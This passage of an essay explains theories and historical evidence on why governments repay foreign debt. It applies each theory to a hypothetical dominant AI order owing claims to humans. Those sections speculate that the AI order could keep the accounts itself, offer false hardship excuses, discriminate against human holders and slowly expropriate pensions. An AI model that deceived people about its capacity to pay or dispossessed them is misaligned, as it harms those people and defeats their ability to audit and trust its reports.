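In 2015, during the Greek and Argentine debt crises, Bulow and Rogoff returned to the dispute in *Why do countries repay their debts?*, a column on the World Economic Forum's website. They conceded that economists had mostly preferred Eaton and Gersovitz's approach, which requires no knowledge of courts or the International Monetary Fund, but they thought it fitted the facts badly.

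Their best evidence is about law. If governments pay only to protect their reputations, it shouldn't matter which country's law governs a bond. But when Greece's official lenders decided that private creditors should take losses, they imposed a write-down of 53.5 percent on bonds under Greek law and could not force a significant one on bonds under British law. The economists Benjamin Hébert and Jesse Schreger found that when American courts unexpectedly ruled in favor of Argentina's creditors, markets judged a default much more likely. Both cases show that legal rights affect who gets paid, but not that governments pay because they fear losing trade. The column suggests that the greatest threat to Greece was expulsion from the European Union.

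Bulow and Rogoff also cite the timing of countries' borrowing as evidence. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a country borrows in bad years, yet Mexico's foreign debt grew more than tenfold in the 1970s and early 1980s, during an oil boom. The bargaining theory can explain this, because a richer country has more trade to protect and lenders can expect to collect more from it. For the same reason, steady income should make borrowing easier, the opposite of what the smoothing motive implies.

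They add that reputation theory implies governments are tempted to default in good years, when payments are due, although real debt crises come in bad ones. This objection is less convincing. Aguiar and Amador call it a misreading to say that the theory predicts defaults in good years. Lenders who expect the temptation ask for smaller payments in those years and, in return, provide less help in bad ones.

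The World Economic Forum column even interprets exclusion from credit as a legal sanction. If Argentina defaults on Citibank and then borrows from Bank of America, Citibank may claim the repayments. Bank of America therefore has reason not to lend until Argentina settles with Citibank, whatever it thinks of Argentina's character.

Some facts also count against the bargaining theory. Aguiar and Amador describe the evidence on trade sanctions as mixed, and they report research in which restructurings took eight years on average. But in Bulow and Rogoff's model, the two sides settle at once because each is assumed to know everything about the other. Later theories give other reasons for delay: the two sides may wait for the economy to recover, when the government can credibly promise more, or each creditor may hold out, hoping to sign last and get the best terms. Bulow and Rogoff accept that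 the credibility of threats against trade is a "significant question", and they doubt that any test could settle the whole dispute.

### A debtor that gains little from trade

Applied to a dominant AI order, the formula gives a limit of zero unless the AI order gains something from dealing with humans and humans can take that gain away.

Humans who can't coerce the AI order couldn't seize its shipments, but they might refuse to sell to it. If buying from humans saves it $1 trillion a year compared with its next best option, humans could bargain for at most that much on top of the ordinary price of what they sell, or about $120 a year for each person alive. This limit doesn't depend on how rich the AI order is or what humans' shares and pensions entitle them to on paper.

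This sum would also shrink as the AI order learned to make or replace what humans supply, which corresponds to *P* falling toward 1. An earlier settlement wouldn't prevent this, because the debtor can reopen it at any time. In the first row of the table, if *P* stays at 2 for ten years and everyone knows it will then drop to 1, the limit is a little over 2.3 today instead of 6, and zero after ten years.

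Many human claims on AI would be shares, which are easier to erode than debts. Bulow and Rogoff give this as one reason foreign lenders make loans rather than take shares in a country's export industries.

Refusing to trade would also take a lot of coordination. Banks that lend to a government together use cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on all, so that they can negotiate as one. Billions of people have no such arrangement, and those with something to sell might not be the ones with claims to protect. A miner who could still sell metal to the AI order would have to turn down a good price so that a pensioner got paid, and he would probably sell unless human law could stop him.

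## Theory: defaults that lenders excuse

In Bulow and Rogoff's bargaining model, a government pays less in a bad year because its creditors can't extract more. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (Grossman and Van Huyck 1985; journal version 1988) offers a less adversarial explanation, in which lenders know from the start that they will get less in bad years and charge for it. On this view, a loan to a government has an unwritten clause under which the government owes the full sum in good times and less when something has visibly gone wrong. Lenders excuse a shortfall that the clause covers, but they treat any larger shortfall as repudiation and stop lending.

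The model was meant to explain three facts: governments default in identifiably bad times, they usually still repay part of what they owe, and they can usually borrow again soon afterwards. Such quick forgiveness is hard to reconcile with Eaton and Gersovitz's model, in which lenders never lend to a defaulter again. It makes sense if the lenders never thought the borrower had cheated, and some historians interpret the defaults of Philip II of Spain the same way.

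### Insurance inside a loan

Suppose a lender advances 100 for a year and needs to get back 105 on average. One year in five is bad, and in a bad year the lender accepts 40. The payment *x* in good years must then satisfy 0.8*x* + 0.2 × 40 = 105, so *x* is 121.25. The loan carries 21.25 percent interest and the government defaults in about one year in five, but the lender earns an ordinary 5 percent on average.

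Compared with a loan that always repays 105, the government pays 16.25 more in good years and 65 less in bad ones. This is fairly priced insurance, because the expected extra payment (0.8 × 16.25) and the expected saving (0.2 × 65) both equal 13.

A government could try to buy this insurance separately, but then it would have to collect from its insurers after a disaster, which would be expensive if it had spread the risk over thousands of small investors. With a loan, it already has the money and can keep more of it without waiting for anyone to check its claim.

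In the model, a government that could bind itself would pass all its risk to lenders. If *b* is the loan, *ρ* the safe interest rate, *z* this year's income and *z̄* average income, it would promise to pay

(1 + *ρ*)*b* + (*z* − *z̄*)

The government's spending would then be the same every year. The payment falls one for one with income, so the government defaults partially in most bad years and can default completely only in the worst possible year.

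### The temptation in a good year

Real governments can't bind themselves to pay. In a good year, the government in the example could keep the 121.25, but lenders would then expect no repayment from it and stop lending to it. As in Eaton and Gersovitz's model, it pays only if future access to loans is worth at least 121.25 to it today. At a discount rate of 5 percent, access has to be worth about 6.1 a year, after repayments. In a bad year, when the government owes only 40, 2 a year is enough. The government is therefore most tempted to repudiate in good years, when it can most easily pay.

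Insurance alone is unlikely to be worth 6.1 a year. If the government's average income is 1,000 and it has the logarithmic utility used earlier, eliminating these swings is worth only about 0.5. The other 5.5 or so would have to come from investing the borrowed 100 at home, at a return of about 10.5 percent. If the government has no such investments, lenders will lend less than 100. Grossman and Van Huyck find that this limit on lending is more likely to bind when a government is impatient, doesn't much mind risk or has poor investment opportunities.

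Bulow and Rogoff's objection to reputation applies here too. A government that kept the 121.25 could spend about 15.5 of it on a prepaid contract that pays 81.25 if next year is bad and nothing if it is good. That would replace the insurance in the loan and leave almost 106 to invest at home. The excusable-default model holds only if nobody will sell such a contract, or if the government can't count on the seller to pay.

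Alfaro and Kanczuk (2005), in *Sovereign debt as a contingent claim*, put numbers into a related model, in which a government pays higher interest rates after it defaults. Under a wide range of assumptions, the government defaults in good and bad years alike. Their results resemble real data only when they also assume that default reduces output.

### Unable or merely excused

A default can be excusable even when the government could have paid. The government in the example might well be able to find 121.25 in a bad year by cutting its spending, but it is excused because its lenders agreed to bear that risk and charged for it. *Public Debt under Excusable Default* uses a stricter definition, under which a government defaults only when all the money it can raise is less than what it owes. Its model supports debt of 82 percent of annual national output, compared with about 15 percent in the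 strategic-default model that Gelpern and Panizza describe. But that result depends on assuming that governments pay whenever they can, which is what a theory of repayment has to explain.

If lenders excuse bad luck, worse luck should bring larger haircuts. Edwards (2015), in *Sovereign Default, Debt Restructuring, and Recovery Rates*, tested this on 180 restructurings between 1978 and 2010. He counted how many of four shocks had hit each country in the six years before its restructuring: a war or coup, a fall in output of at least 8 percent, a fall of at least 15 percent in export prices relative to import prices, and a currency crisis. In his main estimates, each additional shock was associated with a haircut 4 to 7 percentage points larger.

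His estimates also give a rough standard for judging cases. They imply a haircut of about 63 percent for Greece in 2012, close to the actual 64 percent. For Argentina in 2005 they imply about 47 percent, but creditors lost about 75 percent. Argentina's government maintained that its terms were fair given what the country had been through.

The bargaining theory predicts the same pattern, though, so these results can't show which theory is right.

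### Who decides what kind of year it was

The arrangement works only if someone other than the debtor can tell a bad year from a good one. In the example, the government saves 81.25 by falsely claiming a bad year. If lenders could never check, it would claim a bad year every year and pay 40, so they would lend only about 38.

Lenders can deter false excuses without catching every one. Suppose they catch a false excuse with probability *q* and then stop lending. If access to loans is worth 121.25 in total, just enough to prevent open repudiation, the government will be honest only if 121.25*q* is at least 81.25, which means lenders must catch about two-thirds of false excuses.

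Some excuses are easy to check. *Climate Resilient Debt Clauses (CRDCs)*, from the bond-market trade association ICMA, offers standard wording that defers a country's payments after a severe natural disaster of a kind defined in advance. Economic trouble is easier for a government to fake than a hurricane, because outsiders mostly learn about it from statistics that the government compiles.

Between 2007 and 2012, Argentina's government understated inflation while almost a quarter of its debt was in bonds whose payments rose with the official price index. Morelli and Moretti (2022), in *Information Frictions, Reputation, and Sovereign Spreads*, call this a de facto partial default, although it required no missed payment. Lenders could roughly estimate actual inflation from private price indices.

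Morelli and Moretti measured the damage by looking at the days around each inflation announcement from January 2007 to February 2008. When an announcement took one percentage point off the inflation rate implied by bond prices, the spread on Argentina's dollar bonds rose by about a tenth. Payments on those bonds didn't depend on inflation, so lenders seem to have been revising their opinion of the government. Later announcements had no clear effect, perhaps because that opinion could hardly fall further.

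### Writing the excuse down

A government can also put the clause in writing by issuing securities that pay more when national output (GDP) is high. Argentina did this in its 2005 restructuring to attract creditors who thought its growth forecasts were too low. Holders would share 5 percent of any output above a forecast path, but only in years when both the level and the growth of GDP exceeded the forecast. Total payments could not exceed 48 percent of the securities' face amount.

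The dispute began when Argentina's statistics agency, which is under the economy ministry, switched from measuring output in 1993 prices to 2004 prices. By the new method, the economy grew 2.93 percent in 2013. The government adjusted the threshold for payment to 3.22 percent and announced that it owed nothing. Investors sued in London, arguing that the contract required a different adjustment, one that would pay them whenever they would have been paid under the old method.

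The investors' reading required Argentina to keep calculating GDP by the 1993 method for the life of the securities, which the experts agreed no statistical agency had ever done. Argentina's reading let the debtor influence what it owed by choosing when to update its statistics. In *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), the Court of Appeal sided with the investors on the wording and upheld an award of about €1.3 billion. According to Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York judge dismissed a $650 million claim over the same disputed year because the investors had not met the contract's conditions for suing.

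The London courts never decided whether Argentina had acted in bad faith. Argentina had a respectable reason to update its method of measuring GDP, since the International Monetary Fund thought the old one overstated output and had been pressing for a change. The Court of Appeal observed that "'true' GDP does not exist as a real world concept", and honest methods can give very different results. Argentina's growth in 2008 was 6.76 percent in 1993 prices and 3.10 percent in 2004 prices.

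Later drafters tried to limit the debtor's control over how GDP is measured. IFR's *Support grows for GDP-linked sovereign bonds* describes a model contract under which the central bank, or failing that the IMF, supplies the GDP figure in a dispute. If that doesn't settle the dispute, the contract treats GDP as having grown by 10 percent, as a penalty. In a contract of this kind outlined in slides by the law firm Allen & Overy (2017), the government still does all the calculations, but investors can demand early repayment if it stops publishing GDP.

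Such securities remain rare, and investors demand a higher return for their risk. In *The Premia on State-Contingent Sovereign Debt Instruments*, Igan, Kim and Levy (2021) found high and persistent risk premiums on those issued by Argentina, Greece and Ukraine. Growth is also a poor measure of what a country can afford. If war shrinks an economy by 30 percent and it then grows by 5 percent, it is still more than a quarter smaller than before. Ukraine's finance ministry estimated that the securities issued after the country's 2015 debt crisis could cost it $6 billion to $20 billion between 2025 and 2041 (Komersant, *Ukraine completes restructuring of 2015 GDP warrants*). Ukraine swapped them for ordinary bonds in December 2025.

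### A debtor that keeps the accounts

A dominant AI order might be the debtor, the statistics office and the auditor at once, so humans might be unable to check its excuses for not paying. It would need excuses only while it still wanted someone's trust, but in that case it would lose less trust by giving a false excuse than by openly repudiating human claims.

A dominant AI order would rarely be literally unable to pay. If human claims came to a year of today's world output and the AI order's income were a thousand times that, it could lose 99 percent of its income and still have ten times what it owed. A plea of hardship would therefore mean that it had put other spending first. Grossman and Van Huyck suggest that a ruler's income might be counted only after subtracting "expenditures necessary for its survival", and an AI order could count a great deal as necessary, such as spare power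 plants or defenses against a rival. Humans who couldn't follow its reasoning couldn't show that the spending was unnecessary. Edwards points out that even for ordinary countries, it is hard to say what the capacity to pay depends on.

Humans could still count the excuses. In the example, five bad years in a row would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 five-year periods. But a debtor that expected them to count would cheat less often. If it claimed a bad year in three years out of ten instead of two, lenders would need more than sixty years of records before the excess reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Meanwhile, they would lose about 3 percent a year on average instead of earning 5.

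In this way, partial payment could become expropriation even if no single year looked like a seizure. A pension that shrank by 2 percent a year, each time for a plausible reason, would lose half its value in about 35 years. *Sovereign Default*, a conference chapter on how to define the term, warns that economic definitions already have to set sharp cutoffs on a continuum of creditor losses, and that judgments about a debtor's attitude can look arbitrary.

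Humans might do better to allow no excuses. The insurance in the example is worth about 0.5 a year to a government with an income of 1,000, but only about 0.0005 to a debtor with an income of a million. A very rich AI order would therefore give up almost nothing by promising to pay a fixed amount in all circumstances, ideally in a form that people could check, such as food or electricity. It would still need a reason to keep the promise, and the only one in this model is the wish to borrow again.

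## Theory: default that damages other relationships or the debtor's own economy

A default can harm a government even if no lender retaliates. Allies and trading partners may trust the government less afterwards, or the losses may fall on its own citizens and banks. Neither harm depends on the government wanting another loan, so it can't avoid them by saving instead of borrowing.

### A reputation that covers everything

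Bulow and Rogoff's theorem applies to a government whose only relationship to lose is the one with its lenders. Cole and Kehoe (1996), in *Reputation spillover across relationships*, study a government that has other relationships too. In *Models of Sovereign Debt* (1997), they call a reputation partial if a government's conduct in one relationship affects its standing only there. A reputation is general if partners who see the government cheat in one relationship expect it to cheat in others.

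Suppose an ally, like the lenders in Amador and Phelan's model, can't tell whether a government is committed or opportunistic. A committed government would not repudiate a debt it could afford, so if the government repudiates one, the ally learns that it is opportunistic. The ally may then stop sharing secrets or demand payment in advance. An opportunistic government that values the alliance will therefore repay its lenders to avoid revealing that it is opportunistic.

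This works only if the outside relationship brings lasting benefits. In *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (1997), Cole and Kehoe explain that a government with a good way to save gets only temporary benefits from its bankers, which are not enough to support lending.

An alliance that was about to end would have the same weakness. If a government owes 110 and its alliance brings it 6 a year forever, the alliance is worth 120 today at a discount rate of 5 percent, and the government repays. If the alliance will end in ten years, it is worth only about 46, and the government defaults. With two years left, the government would repay a debt of no more than about 11.

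Lenders themselves can sometimes provide lasting benefits. In *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt* (1994), Cole and Kehoe find that this depends largely on whether bankers can default on what they owe the government, a possibility Kletzer and Wright later explored.

Bulow and Rogoff had already considered wider reputations in 1988. They imagined countries that respond to a default as they would to a tariff increase, by starting a trade war. Fear of a trade war could support some lending, but never more than the debtor would lose in one. Cole and Kehoe don't dispute this limit, but they argue that a government's other relationships can be valuable enough to support large debts.

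A general reputation also has to support all of a government's promises at once, because a government that is about to lose everyone's trust may as well break its other promises too. If its outside relationships are worth 120 and it could gain 50 by breaking treaties, those relationships can support a debt of only 70.

### Separate reputations for separate promises

Partners may not take a default as evidence of the government's general character. Downs and Jones (2002) point out in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that the same state often keeps some treaties much more reliably than others, which would be odd if it had one fixed character. The United States paid its NATO bills while behind on its UN dues, and officials at each organization cared about its payment record with their own organization.

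In their theory, the cost of keeping a promise varies, and a state breaks the promise when the cost exceeds the benefit. Suppose a state gains 3 a year from a fishing treaty and 10 from an alliance, and hard times raise the cost of complying with each to 5. The state breaks the treaty and keeps the alliance. Its ally has no reason to worry, because a cost of 5 wouldn't end a relationship worth 10.

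A breach should therefore worry another partner only if the same sort of trouble makes both promises hard to keep and the state values its relationship with that partner no more than the one it damaged. A default in a recession might reasonably worry trading partners, since recessions also tempt governments to raise tariffs. It would give partners in a defense pact much less reason to worry.

The second condition favors the powerful. When a few Haitian security men turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American policymaker lamented the damage to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone in Germany worried, because nobody there thought the United States valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally. A small state learns more when a great power lets down another small state, because it may be treated the same way.

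Downs and Jones also warn against mistaking punishment for lost trust. Governments that imposed sanctions on South Africa under apartheid wanted to change its behavior, whether or not they thought it would cheat them. A partner that has lost trust reduces cooperation where another breach would hurt it most, while one that wants to punish does so where the offender will suffer most.

New states and new regimes are a partial exception. Others know little about them, so one breach may affect their standing everywhere, though Downs and Jones expect them to develop separate reputations fairly quickly.

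In their theory, observers have the difficult task of judging both why a state broke its promise and how much it valued the relationship. Observers who can't tell may assume the worst. The theory is consistent with Cole and Kehoe's logic but lowers the amount of debt that logic can support. If a government has outside relationships worth 120, but only partners accounting for 15 of that would draw any conclusion from a default, those relationships support at most 15 of debt. Statistics on trade and diplomacy after defaults can help show which figure is closer to the truth.

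### Selling the debt back to citizens

Broner, Martin and Ventura, in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, assume that default carries no penalty. The government in their model cares only about its own citizens and never willingly pays a foreigner. Foreigners can still recover their money by selling their bonds to citizens before the government decides whom to pay.

Suppose a country of 1,000 people owes foreigners 100,000, or 100 per citizen. If nobody paid the foreigners, every citizen would be 100 better off. The foreigners expect nothing from the government, so they would sell a bond with a face value of 100 for 20. A citizen who bought it would make 80 if the government paid citizens. Other citizens see the same profit and bid the price up to 100, so the foreigners lose nothing.

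By the time the government decides, citizens hold all the bonds. Refusing to pay would save the country nothing, because it would only shift money from bondholders to taxpayers. If some citizens had bought more bonds than others, default would also make them poorer than their neighbors. A government that dislikes such inequality will pay.

Broner and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. The citizens would do best if they all boycotted the bonds, but each profits by buying. Their failure to cooperate is costly when the debt falls due, but it is also why foreigners were willing to lend.

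The result depends on what people expect. If everyone thinks the government will pay nobody, the bonds are worthless, so foreigners never buy them. This outcome disappears if governments even slightly prefer to honor debts and nobody's behavior depends on past defaults.

### How a government can block resale

Broner and colleagues present their result as a benchmark, then show what would undermine it. The most obvious threat is that citizens might act together. If a single bank made all their decisions, it would never buy the bonds, because that would only hand money to foreigners. Suppose instead that there is one large buyer alongside small buyers who can afford only a quarter of the bonds at face value. The large buyer then buys some too, to avoid having to redeem them in full later, and the price settles at half of face value. Cooperating doesn't help the creditors, because they aren't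 bargaining with anyone.

Before trading opens, a government can also refuse to pay. But it can't refuse only foreigners, because they would sell their claims to citizens as soon as it promised to pay citizens. It has to enforce all claims or none, including the contracts citizens use to insure one another against bad luck.

Suppose each citizen has 100 if the government enforces all claims. If it enforces none, the country keeps the 10 per person that it owes abroad, so citizens have 110 on average, but luck leaves half of them above that average and half below it by the same amount. With the logarithmic utility used earlier, the government will enforce all claims only if that amount is at least 46. If the country owes foreigners only 1 per person, about 14 is enough. The government can therefore honor small foreign claims along with domestic claims that matter much more.

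Capital controls restrict resale more directly, by stopping citizens from sending money abroad to buy the bonds. They also disrupt trade if officials can't tell a payment for bonds from a payment for imports. In one version of the model, the debtor country produces dates and imports coconuts, and controls that block all payments abroad end the coconut trade. The government therefore imposes them only if its debt is large compared with the gains from trade.

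The amount of debt protected depends on how easily consumers can replace coconuts with dates. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, meaning they are fairly reluctant to switch, the model's condition protects debts of up to about 70 percent of a citizen's normal income. With an elasticity of 5, it protects only about 18 percent. If officials can tell the two kinds of payment apart, they can block only the bond purchases, and foreigners won't lend at all.

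### Banks that hold the government's bonds

In *Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions*, Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi (2014) also assume that a government can't default on foreigners alone, but in their model the damage comes through lending. Banks hold government bonds to store money for future loans and investments. When the government defaults, the banks lose that money, and the businesses that depend on them lose credit.

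In a simplified example, a government owes 60 to foreigners and 40 to domestic banks. Defaulting keeps 60 in the country but costs the banks 40. Banks earn 20 percent on what they invest, and savers lend a bank only as much as a court could recover for them.

If courts can recover half of a bank's revenue, each 1 of the bank's own money supports 2.5 of investment. A default that costs the bank 40 then reduces investment by 100 and profit by 20, so the government gains by defaulting. If courts can recover three quarters, each 1 supports 10 of investment. The same loss then reduces investment by 400 and profit by 80, so the government repays. Better courts make default more costly, even though nobody can use them against the government.

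The example also suggests why governments default in bad times. In a slump, when banks have no profitable investments to make, a default on the bonds they hold does little harm. Foreign lending to banks makes a default more harmful because it lets them invest more.

Gennaioli and colleagues looked for these effects in data from 1980 to 2005, a period with 110 defaults. A banking crisis accompanied 74 of them, starting before the default in 30 cases and in the same year or later in the other 44. In the raw data, private credit grew by 0.32 percent of GDP in the year after a country was in default, compared with 2.39 percent otherwise.

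Much of that gap could reflect recessions that caused both the default and the fall in lending. After adjusting for growth, earlier banking crises, investors' ratings of default risk and other differences between countries, Gennaioli and colleagues still found that default was associated with a fall in private credit of 2.5 percent of GDP. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Credit fell after default by a further 2.5 percent of GDP for each additional standard deviation in banks' holdings of government bonds. This is the most direct evidence for the theory, but it is weak because the sample has only 22 defaults and the result loses statistical significance in one version that also controls for creditors' legal rights. The estimate for those rights is firmer. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 4 went with a further fall of 3.8 percent of GDP. Where rights were weak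 and banks held few bonds, credit may even have risen after default.

Gennaioli and colleagues don't claim to have established causation. Their results suggest that default hurts domestic lending in some countries and hardly at all in others, so this mechanism can't explain every government's repayment.

### Choosing whom not to pay

Bank losses and resale both protect foreign creditors only if the government can't separate their claims from its own citizens'. Broner et al. and Gennaioli et al. relied on research by Federico Sturzenegger and Jeromin Zettelmeyer, who found no systematic discrimination between domestic and foreign creditors in a large sample of defaults.

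Later data look less favorable. SUERF's *Sovereign defaults at home and abroad* reports that more than two thirds of restructurings involved only domestic debt or only external debt. *Sovereign debt issuance and selective default* (Shakhnov and Paczos, 2026) also finds that governments mostly default selectively. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. Erce and Mallucci's *Selective Sovereign Defaults* also considers selective default the norm, but it classifies defaults by the law that governs the debt. Citizens and foreigners can both own bonds issued under either domestic or foreign law, so a government may treat the two kinds of bond differently without singling out foreigners.

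Erce and Mallucci also find that domestic defaults are associated with contractions in credit, and external defaults with falls in imports. This fits the idea that banks suffer when a government defaults on bonds they hold. But it suggests that a government can avoid much of that harm by defaulting only on its external debt. Purely domestic defaults pose a different problem for Broner and colleagues' model, in which the government always wants to pay its citizens.

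In the 1930s, new barriers made it hard for investors to resell German bonds across borders. *Selective Default Expectations*, by Accominotti, Albers and Oosterlinck, compares the yields of identical German bonds in different creditor countries before and after those barriers divided the market. After the division, prices reflected how each country's holders expected Germany to treat them, which depended on how much economic power their country had over Germany. The risk of selective default accounted for a third of the spread on Germany's external bonds.

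### AIs as observers and fellow owners

A general reputation would protect human claims only if a dominant AI order needed the trust of parties who would take a default on humans as a warning about their own treatment. These parties would probably have to be other AIs or separate systems within the order. As with access to credit, even a slight benefit from their trust could support large human claims if the order were rich enough, so the harder question is whether they would see the default as a warning.

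Downs and Jones's theory suggests that many AIs wouldn't see a default on humans as a warning about their own claims. An AI with scarce skills would know that the order valued its cooperation more than humans' cooperation, and it could watch pensions disappear as calmly as German officials watched events in Haiti. The AIs with most to fear would be those that expected to become as dispensable as humans, such as older models awaiting replacement. AIs that could inspect one another's code might not need to draw conclusions from the treatment of humans. Early on, though, an AI order would have few promises on record, like a new state, so AIs might give more weight to how it treated humans.

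The other route requires human claims to be mixed with claims AIs hold. Resale would work only if humans had claims they could sell and separate AIs competed to buy them. Shares and bonds might qualify, but a pension or basic income that only one named person can collect would not. AIs that acted as one would buy nothing, like the single bank. An AI order that recorded every sale could also honor the claims AIs already held and refuse any they bought from humans after a certain date.

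The bank model applies to an AI order only if AI-run firms depend on the same securities as humans and the AI order would have trouble compensating those firms for a default. Governments in default struggle to rescue their banks because they can't easily borrow. An AI order that financed itself could give its own firms new bonds on the day it defaulted.

Human claims might be safest as a small part of a large pool. This idea also appears in the dispute over whether AIs would respect human property to protect their own. If humans held 1 percent of a class of bonds, an AI order that defaulted on the whole class would gain only that 1 percent from humans, and it could lose more from even slight disruption among AI holders. But this protects humans only if their share is also hard to single out, which it would not be if a register listed each owner as human or AI.

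## Default records: when governments stop paying and how lenders treat them afterwards

Foreign governments have sold bonds in London since the 1820s, so economists can check theories of repayment against about two centuries of defaults. From these records they can tell fairly well when governments stop paying, how soon they can borrow again and how much their creditors lose, but they can tell much less about why most governments keep paying.

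### Good years and bad years

If default is a form of insurance, as Grossman and Van Huyck suggest, governments should default when their economies are doing badly. Tomz and Wright (2007) checked this against 169 defaults between 1820 and 2004 in *Do Countries Default in “Bad Times”?* They called a year bad if national output was below its long-run trend.

About 62 percent of the defaults began in bad years, when output was below trend. That is weaker support than it sounds, because nearly half of all years are bad by this definition. Their figures imply that a government in good standing had about a 2.8 percent chance of starting a default in a bad year and 1.6 percent in a good one. Output was on average only 1.6 percent below trend when a default began.

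Deep recessions made surprisingly little difference to whether governments defaulted. Of the countries whose output was more than 7 percent below trend, 4.3 percent began a default that year, compared with 2.3 percent of those whose output was more than 7 percent above trend. Chile defaulted in 1880, when its output was more than 10 percent above trend, but kept paying in 1921, when its output was more than 20 percent below trend.

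Standard models in the tradition of Eaton and Gersovitz predict a much closer link between low output and default. When Tomz and Wright simulated two versions of one such model, at least 85 percent of defaults began in bad years, with output averaging at least 7 percent below trend.

The default record poses two problems for the theory of excusable default, which holds that loans to governments contain an unwritten clause allowing default in hard times. More than a third of defaults began without an obvious excuse, and governments in good standing got through about 97 percent of bad years without defaulting.

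Some of the defaults in good years may have had an excuse that national output doesn't capture, such as a fall in exports or tax revenue, or a rise in world interest rates. Others followed political upheavals that brought in leaders who favored default for opportunistic or ideological reasons. Tomz and Wright conclude that the record probably includes both excusable and inexcusable defaults.

The share of good-year defaults may also be too high because of how they drew the trend. Their method uses later years as well as earlier ones, so a long slump after a default pulls the trend down and makes the default year look better than it was. Panizza's *Do Countries Default in Bad Times?* used econometrician James Hamilton's method, which predicts each year's output from earlier years, and got results closer to what the standard models predict.

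### What creditors lose and what they earn

*Sovereign Defaults* (Cruces and Trebesch, 2011) estimates creditors' losses, or haircuts, in 180 restructurings of debts to foreign banks and bondholders in 68 countries up to 2010. The average haircut was 37 percent, and the middle half ranged from 23 to 53 percent. Deals that only postponed payments cost creditors 24 percent on average, while those that also reduced the debt cost them 65 percent.

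Lenders to American companies did worse than lenders to governments, with an average haircut of 64 percent between 1982 and 2005, even though they could go to court. One likely reason is that many companies default because they are worth less than they owe, while a government in default can still collect taxes.

*Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2019) takes the record back to 1815 and finds an average haircut of 44 percent across 313 restructurings. Outright repudiation is rare, and the worst losses tend to follow wars, revolutions and the collapse of empires, as in Russia, China and Austria-Hungary.

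They also collected monthly prices for 1,552 foreign-currency government bonds traded in London and New York. A portfolio of these bonds returned an average of 6.9 percent a year after inflation and all default losses, about 4 percentage points more than British or American government bonds.

Lenders can do this well despite frequent defaults because the bonds pay so much interest. Suppose a government pays a spread of 6 percentage points and has a 5 percent chance each year of imposing a 44 percent haircut. The expected loss is 2.2 points a year, which leaves the lender 3.8 points ahead. Lenders on these terms can lend again without forgiving or forgetting a default. Argentina returned to the market in 2016, months after settling its seventh default, and soon sold a 100-year bond.

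The size of this premium depends on the sample and on how returns are measured. An earlier study by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton, covering ten countries from 1850 to 1983, put it at only 0.4 points. Their sample included city and company bonds, which paid less, and two disastrous borrowers, Russia and Turkey, weighed heavily in the average. They also assumed that investors held each bond to the end, whereas Meyer and colleagues average yearly returns. The newer figure is of little use for the 1970s and 1980s, when banks did most of the lending to poorer countries. Another study that Meyer and colleagues cite found that lending to developing countries earned no premium between 1970 and 2000.

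### How soon somebody lends again

Eaton and Gersovitz assumed that lenders shut out a defaulter forever. Previous estimates put the typical exclusion at three to seven years, but even that now looks too long. *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) uses confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds from 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. It counts exclusion as over once any private foreign lender increases the amount it has lent to the government. By that measure, 61 percent of defaulters were borrowing again within a year, and the median exclusion lasted nine months. More than three quarters found new credit before settling with their old creditors.

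Most earlier studies assumed that a government in default could not borrow, so they looked for new loans only after it had settled. They also measured borrowing by a country's total private foreign debt, which falls whenever repayments exceed new loans. Ecuador's total fell for six straight years around its 1999 default, and researchers commonly date its return to the market to 2005. But Ecuador borrowed throughout, including from groups of banks led by Deutsche Bank and BBVA in 2003 and 2004.

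A single new loan is a weak test of renewed access to credit, especially since a bank may lend to a struggling government just to help it pay the interest on its old loans. Graf von Luckner and Horn tried stricter tests. The median exclusion rises to 12 months if a lender has to double its exposure before the loan counts, and to 14 months if only lenders with no existing claims on the government count.

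The lasting damage from a default is the loss of lenders. More than half of a defaulter's private foreign creditors never lend to it again, and those that do tend to specialize in lending to risky governments. New credit falls by 53 percent on average and by more than 80 percent around the fourth year, and it takes over a decade to recover fully.

Bond investors are much less forgiving than banks. Ten years after defaulting, more than half of governments still hadn't sold a new international bond. In 1827, after Spain tried to list a new bond while in default on its old ones, the London Stock Exchange made it a rule not to recognize trades in the new bonds of any government that hadn't paid what it owed on earlier loans.

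Some of the fall in credit probably has causes other than the default. A recession or political crisis in the defaulting country could explain part of it, but a general cut in bank lending can't, because the 53 percent figure compares each bank's lending to the defaulter with its lending to other countries in the same year.

### The price of a bad record

Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza found that spreads were about 4 percentage points higher just after a default, but the difference lost statistical significance within two years. Graf von Luckner and Horn found that governments paid only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more interest on new bank loans in the third to fifth years after a default. This estimate probably understates the penalty, because the data exclude loans that governments turned down as too expensive.

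Cruces and Trebesch argue that such averages obscure a large difference between mild and severe defaults. In their main estimates, a haircut 22 percentage points larger is associated with a spread 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth years. With a haircut that much larger, a government is also about half as likely to regain market access in any given year. The spread estimates rest on only 27 restructurings in 23 countries.

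These results depend on the method. *Sovereign Default and Government Reputation* (Fourakis, 2025) describes a version of the same estimates that separates the size of the haircut from the fact of having restructured. In that version, the average defaulter pays 1.5 to 3 points more for two years and almost nothing extra afterwards, and the size of the haircut matters only from about the third year. Luis Catão and Rui Mano found a large and lasting premium regardless of the size of the haircut.

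A good record should also make borrowing cheaper. The political scientist Michael Tomz argues in *Reputation and International Cooperation* that lenders charge new borrowers a premium because they know little about them, and lower it as the borrowers keep paying, much as in Amador and Phelan's model.

Colombia's experience counts against this view. It was widely considered the only large Latin American country not to have defaulted in the 1980s, and its chief debt negotiator hoped that this would make later borrowing easier. In a VoxEU column, Caselli and colleagues examined whether Colombia benefited in August 1998, when Russia defaulted and investors fled emerging markets. Capital flows to the seven largest Latin American economies fell from $100 billion to $37 billion in a year. A good repayment record should have been especially valuable then, but Colombia's spreads seem to have risen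 even more than its neighbors'.

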